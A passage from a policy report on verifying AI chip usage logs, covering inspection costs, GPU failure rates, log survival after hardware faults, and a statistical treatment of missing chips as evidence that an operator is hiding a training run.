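For an AI chip that lacks the hardware for attestation, Shavit suggests permanently pairing it with a host processor that has it. The chip and its host would then have to be transported together.

The table gives rough costs for one round of 63 chips, each in a different eight-chip server. It assumes a server is out of use for four hours whenever someone works on it, and for a week if it goes to a laboratory. Shipping costs $2,000 each way for a server and $500 for a single module. A visit costs about $3,000, based on Grunewald's estimate for location checks, but a visit to read logs would cost more.

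| | Data center | Neutral laboratory | Return request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What travels | Inspectors, on seven visits | 63 whole servers | 63 single modules |
| Cost of idle chips | $2,000 | $81,000 | $4,000 |
| Travel or shipping | $21,000 | $252,000 | $63,000 |
| Examination for tampering | Mostly by eye | X-rays and dismantling | Depends on the office |
| Time the operator has with a chip after learning its number | About an hour | Hours or days | Up to 48 hours |

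Training runs can make the disruption much more expensive. If all 100,000 chips are working on one run, and each stop and restart takes ten minutes, 63 interruptions would waste about $1 million. Naming all of a site's chips at once would cut the number of interruptions to seven and the waste to about $111,000.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would add little to the work that data centers already do. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the operator in the worked example replaces about 450 chips a year. Returning 63 chips per round would add about 770 removals a year, nearly tripling the total. Their argument holds for occasional location checks but not for log inspections on this scale.

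Return requests also give the operator a day or two alone with a chip that it knows the inspector will examine. This matters little for proving where the chip is, but it's a serious weakness when the log exists only on the chip. The inspector would do better to read all 63 logs at the data center, and to seal a few of those chips on the spot and send them to a laboratory.

### What remote video can show

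A video inspection is cheaper than a visit. Avellar and Grunewald describe fixed cameras whose identity can be verified with a built-in key, and live tours in which staff walk through the building as the inspector directs. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, the inspector would ask for unpredictable actions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. Nuclear inspectors also use laser scanners to detect movement around guarded objects.

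These precautions help show that the video is real and that something with the right label is in the room, but not that the object is a working AI chip. The replicas in the Super Micro case would have looked just as good in genuine live video.

An inspector can't confirm a log's contents by video, because the operator controls what appears on its screens. If the staff send the signed log as a file, the inspector can check the signature without the video. Video also can't show that the chip in the picture produced the signature, or reveal signs of tampering such as fresh solder under a heat sink. It is more useful between visits, for example to confirm that seals are intact and that nobody has moved a server.

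### An hour, a day or a week of notice

The longer an operator has before an inspection, the more it can change:

| Notice | What the operator could do | What earlier uploads would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | Delete files, change firmware, or restore old logs if the server's software can write to the flash | Erasing hashes more than a day old, or hiding a firmware change if chips also upload attestations |
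| A day | Rework the memory of a few chips by hand, swap labels, or move servers between nearby sites | Gaining much from reworked memory, since the archive has the older hashes |
| A week | Build replicas, bring chips back from abroad, or spend up to $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on forging transcripts | Submitting a newly forged transcript, if the operator has already uploaded the transcripts' hashes |

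With daily uploads, an operator could erase only the hashes recorded since the last upload, which cover at most a day. The chance that a chip has taken a snapshot in the last day is about 10%, so erasing those hashes would rarely remove anything useful from the records of a 30-day run.

Uploads help much less if the operator has modified the chips to send false hashes from the start. The remaining evidence is then physical, and the operator can remove a modified chip during the notice period and report it as broken. Inspectors should therefore give as little notice as possible for tampering checks, even if they already have all the hashes.

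Keeping inspectors on site removes the notice period. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would start on site, with ongoing physical access to the chips, and would probably need to make fewer inspections once chips have tamper-resistant monitoring. That order makes sense because inspectors can start work before such chips are available.

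### How ready are such inspections?

Ansari rates physical inspections in general as currently deployable, but warns that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. A log inspection, however, would need short-notice visits, hardware attestation and destructive tests. Ansari cites a four-level scale for AI audits that includes all three in its top level, which the scale's creators consider not yet technically or organizationally feasible. A log inspection would also need a reliable way to check transcripts, which Ansari says still requires research and development.

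Avellar and Grunewald describe site visits as an established method. They rate site visits and return requests as equally effective for finding out where chips are, and remote video one step lower. They based these ratings on their own judgment, without field tests.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors, six included challenge inspections, and only four included on-chip verification. They expect inspectors, cameras and other monitoring to be enough to control known sites, with switching off the power as a last resort. However, they considered only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which seem at least as likely to stop an inspection.

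Shavit recommends that companies start practicing inspections with nonprofits and government bodies. They could practice much of the process on today's H100s by drawing a sample, checking attestations, removing modules and photographing boards. The lifetime memory-error totals that these chips already store could substitute for a usage log. A few trials would show how many chips an inspector can check in a day, for which there is now only Shavit's estimate.

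## How often do AI chips fail, and what happens to their records?

An honest operator of 100,000 H100s probably loses between 40 and 270 chips to permanent failure or repair in each 30-day round. Many more chips stop for minutes or hours and then resume with their logs intact. An inspector needs to know how many failures are normal, because an operator that has wiped or hidden a log can always claim that the chip broke.

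### Six replacements among 1,056 GPUs

Avellar and Grunewald's figure of 0.45% a year comes from *Story of Two GPUs* by Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025). The paper covers Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that researchers across the United States share. It tracks Delta's 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) over 895 days and its 608 H100s over 146 days.

In that time, staff replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, assuming failures occur at random.

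| | Chip-years | Chips replaced | Replaced per year | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1,099 | 4 | 0.36% | 0.10% to 0.93% |
| H100 | 243 | 2 | 0.82% | 0.10% to 3.0% |
| Both | 1,342 | 6 | 0.45% | 0.16% to 0.97% |

The 0.45% failure rate is calculated correctly, but it is based on six failed chips. The 0.82% estimate is more relevant to a fleet of H100s, although only two failed chips are behind it. At that rate, the operator in the worked example might replace about 820 chips a year, but the number could be as low as 100 or as high as 3,000.

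Other data centers may also have higher failure rates than Delta. Delta's count leaves out the testing period before normal operation, when errors were almost ten times as frequent and staff also replaced hardware. A new data center would therefore lose more chips in its first months. Delta's H100s also had an average utilization of only 41%. They sit in "superchips" that join each GPU closely to a host processor, and Cui and colleagues warn that ordinary H100s may fail differently.

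The two groups of chips produced 16,642 serious errors and recovery events, or about 2,800 for every chip replaced. Most were memory-management errors, which a bug in a user's program can also cause. The A100s also had 3,857 errors in the GSP, a small processor on the GPU that does some of the driver's work, and 1,922 in NVLink, the connection between GPUs. The H100s had three GSP errors and no NVLink errors, but they had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the A100s, probably because each H100 has more than twice as much memory.

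### Failures in large training runs

Studies of training clusters usually count interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server has eight GPUs, that is about 10 interruptions a year per 100 chips. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, or 17 a year per 100 chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days in a cluster of 504 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 22 a year per 100 chips.

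These rates are high because one faulty part of any kind can stop a whole training run. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each link between servers and network switches lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour. At that rate, link failures could interrupt training 55 times a day even if no chip failed.

Meta's list of causes gives a rough estimate of how many chips break. Of the 678 interruptions, 214 came from faults in the GPUs' memory, computing circuits or thermal parts. If the operator had to remove a chip after each of these faults, it would lose about 3.3% of its chips a year. The real figure is probably lower, since many of these chips would recover after a reset. But the estimate also omits some GPU faults, which the list counts under devices on the server's internal bus.

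| Basis of the estimate | Chips removed per year | Per 30-day round, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of Delta's GPUs | 0.45% | 37 |
| Delta's H100s | 0.82% | 68 |
| Every GPU fault in Meta's job | 3.3% | 272 |

### From a stopped job to a dead chip

Only some failures threaten a log kept in flash memory on the chip's board:

| Event | What the operator does | Effect on the log |
|---|---|---|
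| Interrupted job | Restarts the program | None |
| Reset | Restarts the chip or its server | Loses only what the chip had not yet saved |
| Removal for repair | Sends the chip away | None, unless the repairer erases or replaces the flash |
| Permanent loss | Scraps the chip | Depends on which part failed |

Restarting is often enough to fix a failure. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, while a study of 256 GPUs put the share at 73%. In Lablup's cluster, ten of the 17 failures came with an Nvidia error code. The standard response was to restart the program in two cases, reset the GPU in six and reboot the server in two. Staff replaced one GPU that had produced no error code, after its server stopped recognizing it.

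Resetting a GPU can take hours. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), a preprint of the Delta study, describes how staff let the other jobs on the server finish, then reboot it and run a health check. Only if the reset fails do they test the GPU further and, if necessary, replace it. This process took 2.2 hours on average for the H100s, but one memory error put a server out of use for 19 hours.

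Delta's H100 servers were available about 99.3% of the time, if we cautiously assume that every serious error takes a server out of use. At that rate, up to 700 of the 100,000 chips would be down at any moment, and the 63 sampled chips would include at least one of them in about one round in three. When that happens, the inspector can usually wait until the afternoon to check the chips that were down.

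Operators also keep spare chips to cover these gaps. Cui and colleagues calculate that a month-long job on 608 H100s would need about 5% more chips as spares, and Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers in reserve. For the fleet in the worked example, 5% is 5,000 chips. That is enough to hide a 30-day training run at the EU threshold, so spares have to stay in the sample.

### Why published rates differ so much

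The studies count different things, and put on the same scale, their figures are thousands of times apart:

| Event | Source | Per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious error or recovery event | Cui and colleagues | 1,240 |
| Failure, expected with 100,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | 29 |
| Failure, 504 GPUs | Lablup | 22 |
| Unexpected interruption, Llama 3 | Meta's figures, from Lablup | 17 |
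| Interruption, 32,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | 10 |
| Replacement | Cui and colleagues | 0.45 |

Failure figures can differ even for a single training run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta as reporting a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. If this refers to Llama 3, it implies about 466 failures in 54 days, more than the run's 419 unexpected interruptions from all causes, so the figure probably includes planned stops. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, but scaling up the rate from their smaller job gives one every 50 minutes. The larger cluster may have been less reliable, or the two figures may cover different events.

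It also matters whether a rate is per server or per chip. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2% to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. That would be about a quarter to a half of all chips every year if the rates are per chip, but only 3% to 7.5% if they are per server, with eight chips in each server and one chip at fault each time.

Some of the variation is real. Lablup's GPUs ran at over 99% utilization during stable training, more than twice the average for Delta's H100s. Operators also differ in how long they keep faulty machines in service. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) notes that machines with earlier faults are more likely to fail again, even after repair, so BlueLM's developers exclude them from large runs. Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that finding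 40 such "lemon" servers helped cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%. An operator that removes these servers early will report more removals and fewer interruptions than one that keeps resetting them.

Inspectors should probably make their own estimate of the failure rate for each chip model and age. Even 450 replacements a year would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. An operator could inflate its count to make later losses look normal, so inspectors should compare it with other operators' figures and the chipmaker's warranty returns.

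### Which failures make a log unreadable

Nobody has yet tried to recover a usage log from a dead AI chip, so the table is inferred from how the hardware works. It assumes that the log is made up of signed entries stored in a separate flash memory chip on the AI chip's board.

| What failed | State of the log | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's working memory | Intact | Operator or inspector, if the chip still starts |
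| Power circuits on the board | Probably intact, unless a surge reached the flash | A laboratory that removes the flash |
| Firmware, after a crash | Intact | Operator or inspector, after a reset |
| Firmware, after a bad update | Probably intact | The chipmaker, using signed recovery firmware |
| Connection to the server | Intact | Anyone with a working server of the right type |
| Network | Intact, but uploads stop | Operator or inspector, at the site |
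| Building, in a fire or flood | Often lost | A laboratory, if the flash survived |

Memory faults cause many interruptions but rarely put the log at risk. The H100 can replace faulty rows of memory with spare ones, or stop the affected program and stop using the bad area. Cui and colleagues found that these methods contained 92% of uncorrectable errors and left the GPU usable. Parts of the memory may still become unreadable. The firmware should therefore list any areas missing from a snapshot, so that an honest operator doesn't have to explain why the file is incomplete.

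If a chip's power circuits are dead, its records are harder to check. A laboratory could remove the flash memory and check the signatures on its entries, but without the protected counter it could not tell whether the operator had deleted the newest ones. Only an outside copy of the log would expose such a deletion.

Logging should have its own small processor rather than depend on a busy component such as the GSP. More than 99% of the GSP errors on Delta's A100s left the GPU in an error state, and recovery needed a reset or reboot. Cui and colleagues add that Amazon's cloud division recommends switching the GSP off to make GPUs more stable. If the log ran on the GSP, honest operators would have a good reason to switch off the GSP, and the log with it.

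A GPU has "fallen off the bus" when its server can no longer communicate with it, often because of a loose connection. Moving the GPU to another server may make its log readable. If it doesn't, the fault is probably in the chip or its board, and the log has to be read in a laboratory.

A fire or flood may destroy the chips, the disks that hold their snapshots and the operator's local log server at the same time. Flash memory might survive a soaking if a laboratory cleans and dries it before it is powered on, but after a serious fire, probably only the copies in other buildings would remain. Both the hashes and the backup snapshots should therefore be in a different building from the chips.

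### Bad records from working chips

A snapshot can be lost even when its chip is working. In Meta's job, a firmware bug switched some of the servers' disks to read-only mode. A server with that fault could not save new snapshots, so the inspector would later find hashes with no matching files. Sending each snapshot to a second machine within minutes would prevent most such losses.

In silent data corruption, a chip calculates a wrong result and reports no error. Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions to numerical faults and traced them to seven servers, in some cases after several days of work. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million.

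A snapshot taken after such a fault would accurately copy the wrong numbers. Its hash would match the file, but the trusted cluster would get different weights when it repeated the training, so an honest operator would fail the test. The operator should report these faults when it finds them, and the inspector should test other chips from the same run before drawing conclusions.

### Returns, resale and shredding

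Most dead chips don't stay in the data center. If a chip is under warranty, the chipmaker will usually want it back before or soon after supplying a replacement. The log leaves with the chip, and the repairer may fit new flash, which would give the repaired chip a blank log for a legitimate reason. To keep the history, the repairer should copy the old log before starting work, send the copy to the inspector and record the new flash in the registry.

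A working chip can sign a final copy of its log before a sale, but a dead one can't. Dead chips are also a problem for the registry, because they may still be worth money to someone who can repair them. An operator could write off chips as dead, have them repaired and run them in a building that no inspector knows about. At a write-off rate of 0.45% a year, it would take less than five months to write off the 160 H100s needed for a year-long hidden run.

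Operators shred old disks for data security, but they have much less reason to shred an AI chip, which holds little except hashes once the power is off. An inspector can therefore ask an operator to keep dead chips without putting the operator's secrets at much risk. Operators should not shred disks that hold snapshots until the retention period ends, unless they have already copied and checked the files.

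### A procedure for dead chips

A chip's last upload has to happen before it fails, and the failure may come without warning. Some memory faults do show signs in advance. One GPU in Lablup's cluster had 254 memory rows repaired over 55 days, most of them within about a week, before its server stopped detecting it. Firmware could upload the log immediately when repairs speed up like this. But Lablup compared 751 measurements across ten failures and found no single one that gave a consistent warning, and 99% of the GSP errors on Delta had no error before them.

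Daily uploads are therefore the main protection against losing records. A chip that dies has about a 5% chance of holding an unsent hash, so 37 to 272 dead chips per round would lose only about two to 14 hashes out of 300,000. If the hashes stayed on the chips until an inspector collected them, the same failures would put the entire logs of 37 to 272 chips at risk.

The operator then reports the failure. It can't report every error, because at the rate of Delta's H100s the fleet would have about 2,000 a day. A reasonable rule would be to report any chip still down after 24 hours, which would exclude even the 19-hour outage on Delta. The report should give the serial number, the server, the time of the failure, the error codes and the job that was running. The codes are weak evidence on their own, because the driver writes them on a server the operator controls. The operator must also file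 the report before the inspector draws the next sample.

The operator then seals the dead chip in a numbered container and stores it. Since the archive already has nearly all the hashes, the chip is useful mainly for finding tampering and recovering the last entries, so the 210-day minimum should be long enough. That means storing roughly 260 to 1,900 chips at any time. In each round, the inspector picks a few at random, tries them in a working server and sends some to a laboratory.

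Storing dead chips could conflict with the warranty, because the chipmaker may want them back before it replaces them. At $25,000 each, replacing 450 dead chips a year would cost about $11 million. The chipmaker could agree to send replacements before it gets the dead chips back, or it could keep the sealed parts itself until the inspector releases them.

Finally, an inspector watches the operator destroy the chips that nobody wants to repair. If the inspector comes every three months, each visit would cover about 110 to 830 chips. The inspector can't rely on the labels, because an operator could put an H100's label on a worthless older GPU, crush that GPU and keep the H100. A dead chip also can't produce a signature to confirm its identity. The inspector should therefore compare each board with its factory photographs and open a few chips before the operator crushes anything.

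The registry should keep the serial numbers of destroyed chips permanently. If one of those chips later signs a message, the inspector will know that the operator destroyed something else.

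## What does a missing record prove?

A missing record is one that should exist but the operator can't produce, because the chip is dead, offline, lost or blank, or because a snapshot file has disappeared. By itself, it seldom proves much about training. The chip may have failed, the operator may have sold it to a smuggler, or the chip may have taken part in a hidden run. An inspector can often tell these apart by looking at how many records are missing, which ones, and when the operator reported the loss.

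The example in this section is a hidden run that trains the trillion-weight model from Shavit's table. It occupies 4,030 of the operator's 100,000 chips (4.03%) for a year. An inspector who checks 60 random chips over that year, five a month, has a 90% chance of finding it. That assumes the operator hands over every chip the inspector asks for, but an operator hiding a run might claim that a requested chip has failed.

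### Losing thousands of chips, or only the selected ones

The operator could try to hide the run by declaring all 4,030 chips dead. At Delta's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, the whole fleet loses about 37 chips a month, so 4,030 would be more than 100 times the normal number. It would stand out even at a deliberately pessimistic rate of 9% a year, or 750 chips a month, which is nearly three times the estimate from Meta's job. The false claim would also show up on the electricity meter, because the site's power use should fall by about 2.8 megawatts if the chips have really stopped.

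Spreading the false reports over the year would add about 336 a month. At the 0.45% rate, the monthly total would still be ten times the normal one. At the 9% rate, the total would rise from 750 to 1,086. That increase is far too large to be chance, but an inspector who didn't know the normal rate might accept it.

Smaller runs are easier to hide this way. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP needs only about 320 chips for a year, and writing those off gradually adds 27 apparent failures a month. The apparent failure rate would rise from 0.45% to 0.77%, which still fits Delta's data. The fleet's total is therefore a good check only on large runs, at least until inspectors have better failure statistics.

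Shavit suggests that if one operator loses many chips, or they are destroyed beyond recognition, inspectors can investigate whether it is lying to escape oversight. That seems right, but a careful operator can spend much less by waiting until inspectors draw their sample and then losing only the selected chips that took part in the run. Sixty checks select a chip from the run about 2.4 times on average, so the operator has to destroy two or three chips a year, worth about $60,000, to protect a run on $100 million worth of hardware. Nobody would notice two or three extra failures among 450.

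### Why failures must be reported before the draw

This trick works only if the operator learns which chips matter before it has to report which ones are dead. If it must report failures first, it has to guess. To be safe, it would have to report all 4,030 chips as dead, and the mass loss would be obvious again. Reporting half of them would still leave the inspector with a 69% chance of finding the run.

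Nuclear inspectors have used the same idea for decades. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial in 1993 at a Westinghouse nuclear fuel plant. Every day, staff entered declarations about uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies into a computer "mailbox" before they knew whether anyone would come to check. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency arrived unannounced eight times.

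The approach also requires the plant to keep newly declared items available for an agreed time. Inspectors could then draw statistical conclusions about all the items, including those that arrived when no inspector was there. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) reports that some plants had already used mailbox declarations for two decades.

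For AI chips, the equivalent is a signed daily list of every chip that is dead or offline, and a rule that the operator keeps dead chips in sealed storage. The inspector can still draw a listed dead chip in the sample, and the operator then has to produce it.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a strict version of that second rule. Broken, defective and surplus chips count as working chips until the treaty's technical body has had their destruction certified. Countries may not destroy chips without oversight, and they need permission to salvage or resell the parts. But the chip registers are updated only every 90 days, which leaves plenty of time to invent a failure after a draw.

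### How much one missing chip should change an inspector's mind

Let $h$ be the share of the fleet in the hidden run, 4.03%. Let $m$ be the chance that a randomly drawn chip is missing for innocent reasons. If the operator reports failures once a month, the only chips unexpectedly missing for innocent reasons are those that have failed since the last report. With a failure rate of 0.45% a year, $m$ is one-twelfth of that, or 0.0375%.

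Now compare two operators. The honest one fails to produce a random chip with probability $m$. The other is hiding the run and claims that every selected chip from it is dead, while its remaining chips fail at the normal rate. Its chance of failing to produce a random chip is

$$h + (1-h)m = 0.0403 + 0.9597 \times 0.000375 = 4.07\%.$$

If an inspector draws a single chip, it is 108 times as likely to be missing when the operator is hiding something as when the operator is honest (4.07% versus 0.0375%). At a failure rate of 9% a year, $m$ rises to 0.75%, the hiding operator's chance rises to 4.75%, and the ratio falls to 6.3.

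The probability of concealment also depends on what the inspector believed beforehand. Suppose one operator in 100 is hiding a run like this, so the odds are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio. At the lower failure rate, the odds become 108 to 99, a probability of 52%. At the higher rate, the probability is 6%.

These figures apply to a single draw, however, and the inspector makes 60. An operator that hid every selected chip would lose about 2.4 of them over the year, so the 59 chips that it did produce are evidence of honesty. Each one multiplies the ratio by $1-h$, or 0.96. With $k$ chips missing out of 60, the ratio is

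$$\left(1 - h + \frac{h}{m}\right)^{k}(1-h)^{60-k}.$$

For one missing chip at the 0.45% rate, this is $108.4 \times 0.9597^{59} = 9.6$. At the 9% rate, it is 0.56, which slightly favors innocence. The table also includes the 3.3% rate estimated from Meta's job.

| Missing chips | Ratio at 0.45% | Chance of concealment | Ratio at 3.3% | Chance of concealment | Ratio at 9% | Chance of concealment |
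|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, in a single draw | 108 | 52% | 16 | 14% | 6.3 | 6% |
| None of 60 | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| One of 60 | 9.6 | 9% | 1.4 | 1.4% | 0.56 | 0.6% |
| Two of 60 | 1,080 | 92% | 22 | 18% | 3.7 | 4% |
| Three of 60 | 122,000 | 99.9% | 365 | 79% | 24 | 20% |

We can check the 9% by counting operators. Out of 1,000 operators, 990 are honest and ten are hiding a run. At the 0.45% rate, an honest operator has a 2.2% chance of exactly one missing chip in 60 draws, so about 22 of the 990 will have one. A hiding operator has a 21% chance, so about two of the ten will. So about two of the 24 operators with one missing chip are hiding a run.

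An inspector who counts the one missing chip but ignores the 59 good ones would therefore be far too suspicious. This holds for any size of suspected run. Even a run on about 1.7% of the fleet, the size that best fits one missing chip in 60, gives a ratio of only 17.

The calculation treats failures as independent, which they often aren't. If a burst pipe ruins a server and the inspector has drawn two of its chips, the inspector should count them as one accident. The calculation also leaves out theft and smuggling. An operator that has secretly sold 4,030 chips will fail to produce them as often as one hiding a training run, so the inspector can't tell from the missing chips which offense the operator committed.

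Faster reporting makes the same missing chip much more informative, because fewer innocent failures are waiting to surprise the inspector:

| How often the operator reports failures | Ratio for one missing of 60 at 0.45% | At 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 3.2 | 0.24 |
| Every month | 9.6 | 0.56 |
| Every day | 289 | 15 |

With daily reports, one unreported missing chip raises the probability of concealment from 1% to 74% if the failure rate is 0.45%, and to 13% if it is 9%. Daily reporting would take almost no extra work, since the list for this fleet would have one or two new entries a day at the lower rate and about 25 at the higher one.

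### Signs of concealment

Real failures usually leave traces that are hard to fake, so two operators with the same number of missing chips may deserve very different treatment if only one can show such traces.

The timing of a failure is probably the most telling evidence. At an annual failure rate of 0.45%, the chance that a particular chip dies in a particular hour is about one in two million. At 9%, it is about one in 100,000. A chip that dies in the hour after the inspector names it needs a very good explanation. The inspection itself may have caused the failure, since shutting down a server and pulling out a module can break hardware that was already weak. Inspectors should record how often chips die during visits to all operators, so they know how much to allow for this.

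Missing chips may also have something in common, as faulty entries in financial accounts may. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard on audit sampling, suggests checking whether faulty entries share a location, period or type of transaction. The auditor may then examine every item with that feature. The standard also warns that such a pattern may be intentional and point to fraud.

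When several AI chips in the same rack die, there is often an innocent explanation, such as a bad power supply or a coolant leak. An innocent explanation is harder to find when the dead chips were spread over many racks but ran the same job. Of the 37 chips that die across the fleet each month, only about 1.5 should be in a given job of 4,030 chips by chance. Ten or more deaths in that job would happen by chance less than once in 200,000 months, but the cause could still be innocent, because a demanding job might wear its chips out faster.

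A dead chip's hardware is also evidence. The log is stored in separate flash memory, which most faults leave intact. If the processor and the flash are both ruined but the board looks fine, the operator has to explain two failures instead of one. An operator who can't produce the dead chip has broken the storage rule, whatever happened to it.

With daily uploads, the inspector can also compare the reported time of failure with the last upload. If the operator says the chip failed on the 20th but the uploads stopped on the 1st, there is no record of what the chip did for 19 days. A chip that uploaded normally until it failed is not suspicious, because many failures come without warning.

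Power and repair records help most when someone other than the operator keeps them. The operator can edit its own repair tickets, but it can't easily edit the chipmaker's warranty files. An honest operator will normally claim a free replacement for a failed $25,000 chip, but one that is hiding something may prefer not to send the chip to anyone who might read its log.

An operator may also say that a chip has no records because it was switched off. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to work, so there are many ways to show that they are not running. The operator could stack them on a table. But a chip on a table today could have been in a rack last week, so the operator should report the chip as idle when removing it from the rack, and the inspector should seal it.

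An inspector could combine these signs by multiplying their ratios. For example, if a missing warranty claim were five times as likely under concealment, it would raise the 9% probability for one missing chip in 60 to about 33%. Nobody has measured such ratios for AI chips, so the five is only an illustration. The signs also aren't independent, since an operator that fakes a failure will probably fake the repair ticket too.

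### When the hash survives and the file is gone

If chips upload their hashes daily, very little evidence is lost when a chip dies. It is then more serious if the operator can't produce a snapshot file whose hash is in the archive.

Innocent losses of this kind should be rare, because the operator can keep as many copies as it likes. If it keeps two copies in separate buildings, and each has a 1% chance of being lost during the retention period, the chance of losing both is about one in 10,000. An inspector who draws 63 chips a round asks for about 190 files, and would find an innocent loss about once in 50 rounds. But across the whole fleet, about 30 of the 300,000 files from each round would be lost at the same rate.

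The operator should therefore check its files regularly and report the lost ones before the draw, as it does with dead chips. A file that disappears only after the inspector asks for it is much stronger evidence than a dead chip, because a chip can fail even when its owner does everything right.

### Five ways to treat a missing chip

A rule for missing chips can lead to false accusations against honest operators or make it worthwhile to destroy evidence. The table compares five rules, again for 990 honest operators with 60 checks each and monthly failure reports.

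| Rule | Effect on the 990 honest operators in a year | Does destroying selected chips pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the chip | None | Yes, it hides the run completely |
| Draw a replacement | None | Yes, at slightly greater cost |
| Investigate | 22 investigations at 0.45%, 360 at 9% | Only if the investigation finds nothing |
| Count the chip as fully used | Harmless at 0.45%, but could put all of them over the limit at 9% | Only up to the operator's allowance |
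| Presume a violation | 22 false accusations at 0.45%, 360 at 9% | No |

Drawing a replacement for each missing chip fails for the same reason as ignoring missing chips, even though the inspector still reads 60 logs. If a replacement also comes from the hidden run, the operator can report that chip dead too. Drawing replacements would only raise the number of chips the operator has to destroy from 2.4 to about 2.5 a year.

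The British audit standard lets an auditor replace a selected item only when the planned test does not apply to it, as with a properly voided bank check. If the paperwork is lost and the auditor has no suitable alternative test, the auditor must count the item as an error. For AI chips, the equivalent of a voided check is a chip with a destruction certificate dated before the sample was drawn, which the inspector can safely replace in the sample.

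**Investigating** is the rule that Avellar and Grunewald propose for failed return requests, without any presumption of guilt.

An inspector can investigate a missing chip quickly by reading the logs of the other seven chips in its server, because chips in the same server nearly always work on the same large run. If a hidden run has lasted 30 days, at least one of those logs almost certainly contains a hash from it. If the chip really did fail by accident, the seven logs should match the operator's account. To defeat this check, the operator would have to lose all eight chips at once. The inspector could then check the neighboring servers, and losing those chips too would be even harder to explain.

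**Counting the chip as fully used** means assuming the worst about it. Election auditors also assume the worst when they can't find a ballot that should exist. In *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012), Bañuelos and Stark replace the missing ballot with an imaginary one that counts most against the reported result. They prove that this keeps the audit's error rate within its promised limit, though it requires examining more ballots. *MERGE* (2024), a design for voting at remote locations, uses the method for paper ballots delayed or lost in the mail.

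The method can't be applied directly to chips, because one bad ballot shifts the count only a little, while one incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a whole training run. If the inspector assumed that each missing chip held such a snapshot, they would be presuming a violation whenever a chip was missing.

A milder version charges the operator for the computing that the chip could have done. One H100 running flat out for a 30-day round performs $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, so a single missing chip hardly matters. The total for the fleet can matter a great deal. If every chip that dies leaves one round unexplained, the operator builds up this much unexplained computing in a year:

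| Failure rate | Unexplained FLOP per year | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 12% |
| 3.3% | $8.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 87% |
| 9% | $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 240% |

At 9%, an honest operator would seem to have enough unexplained computing for two forbidden runs. Uploading counter summaries daily would solve this, because each dead chip would then leave about a day of computing unexplained instead of a month.

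The inspector can also respond by checking more chips. If the inspector checks 60 chips and none is missing, a run of this size has less than a 10% chance of escaping detection. If the inspector allows for one missing chip that might have belonged to the run, keeping that chance below 10% takes 101 checks. Adding the extra 41 checks only after a chip goes missing saves checks when none is missing, but it gives the operator a second chance to escape detection and raises the overall chance of escape to about 14%.

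An older US audit standard from the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors, is a sensible guide to when missing records are worth pursuing. The auditor first assumes that the missing items are wrong. If that would change the conclusion, the auditor should consider other ways to test them. Otherwise, there is no need to pursue them.

**Presuming a violation** removes the reason to destroy a chip, but at 9% it would condemn more than a third of honest operators every year. An operator's enemies could also frame it by having a hacker or a bribed technician break a selected chip.

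A regulator can punish the loss itself without claiming to know what the chip did. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the last holder in a diverted chip's chain of custody responsible, so that every company in the chain has a reason to prevent diversion. Shavit suggests the same for the wafers and unfinished parts used to make chips.

The penalty for a missing chip is hard to set. Suppose the fine for a forbidden run is $1 billion and the fine for a missing chip is $10 million. An operator that expects a chip's records to reveal a forbidden run would save $990 million by destroying the chip. Equal fines would remove that incentive. But with monthly reports and a 0.45% failure rate, an honest operator has a 2.2% chance each year of failing to produce a selected chip, so it would face an expected fine of about $22 million a year. Daily reports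 would cut this to about $740,000. Harsh penalties are therefore workable only if honest operators very rarely fail to produce a selected chip.

The best first response to a missing record seems to be to investigate and check the neighboring chips. The regime could add the computing charge and the extra checks while the investigation is open, and presume a violation only if the operator has also lost the neighboring chips' records or blocks the inquiry.

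### How courts treat lost evidence

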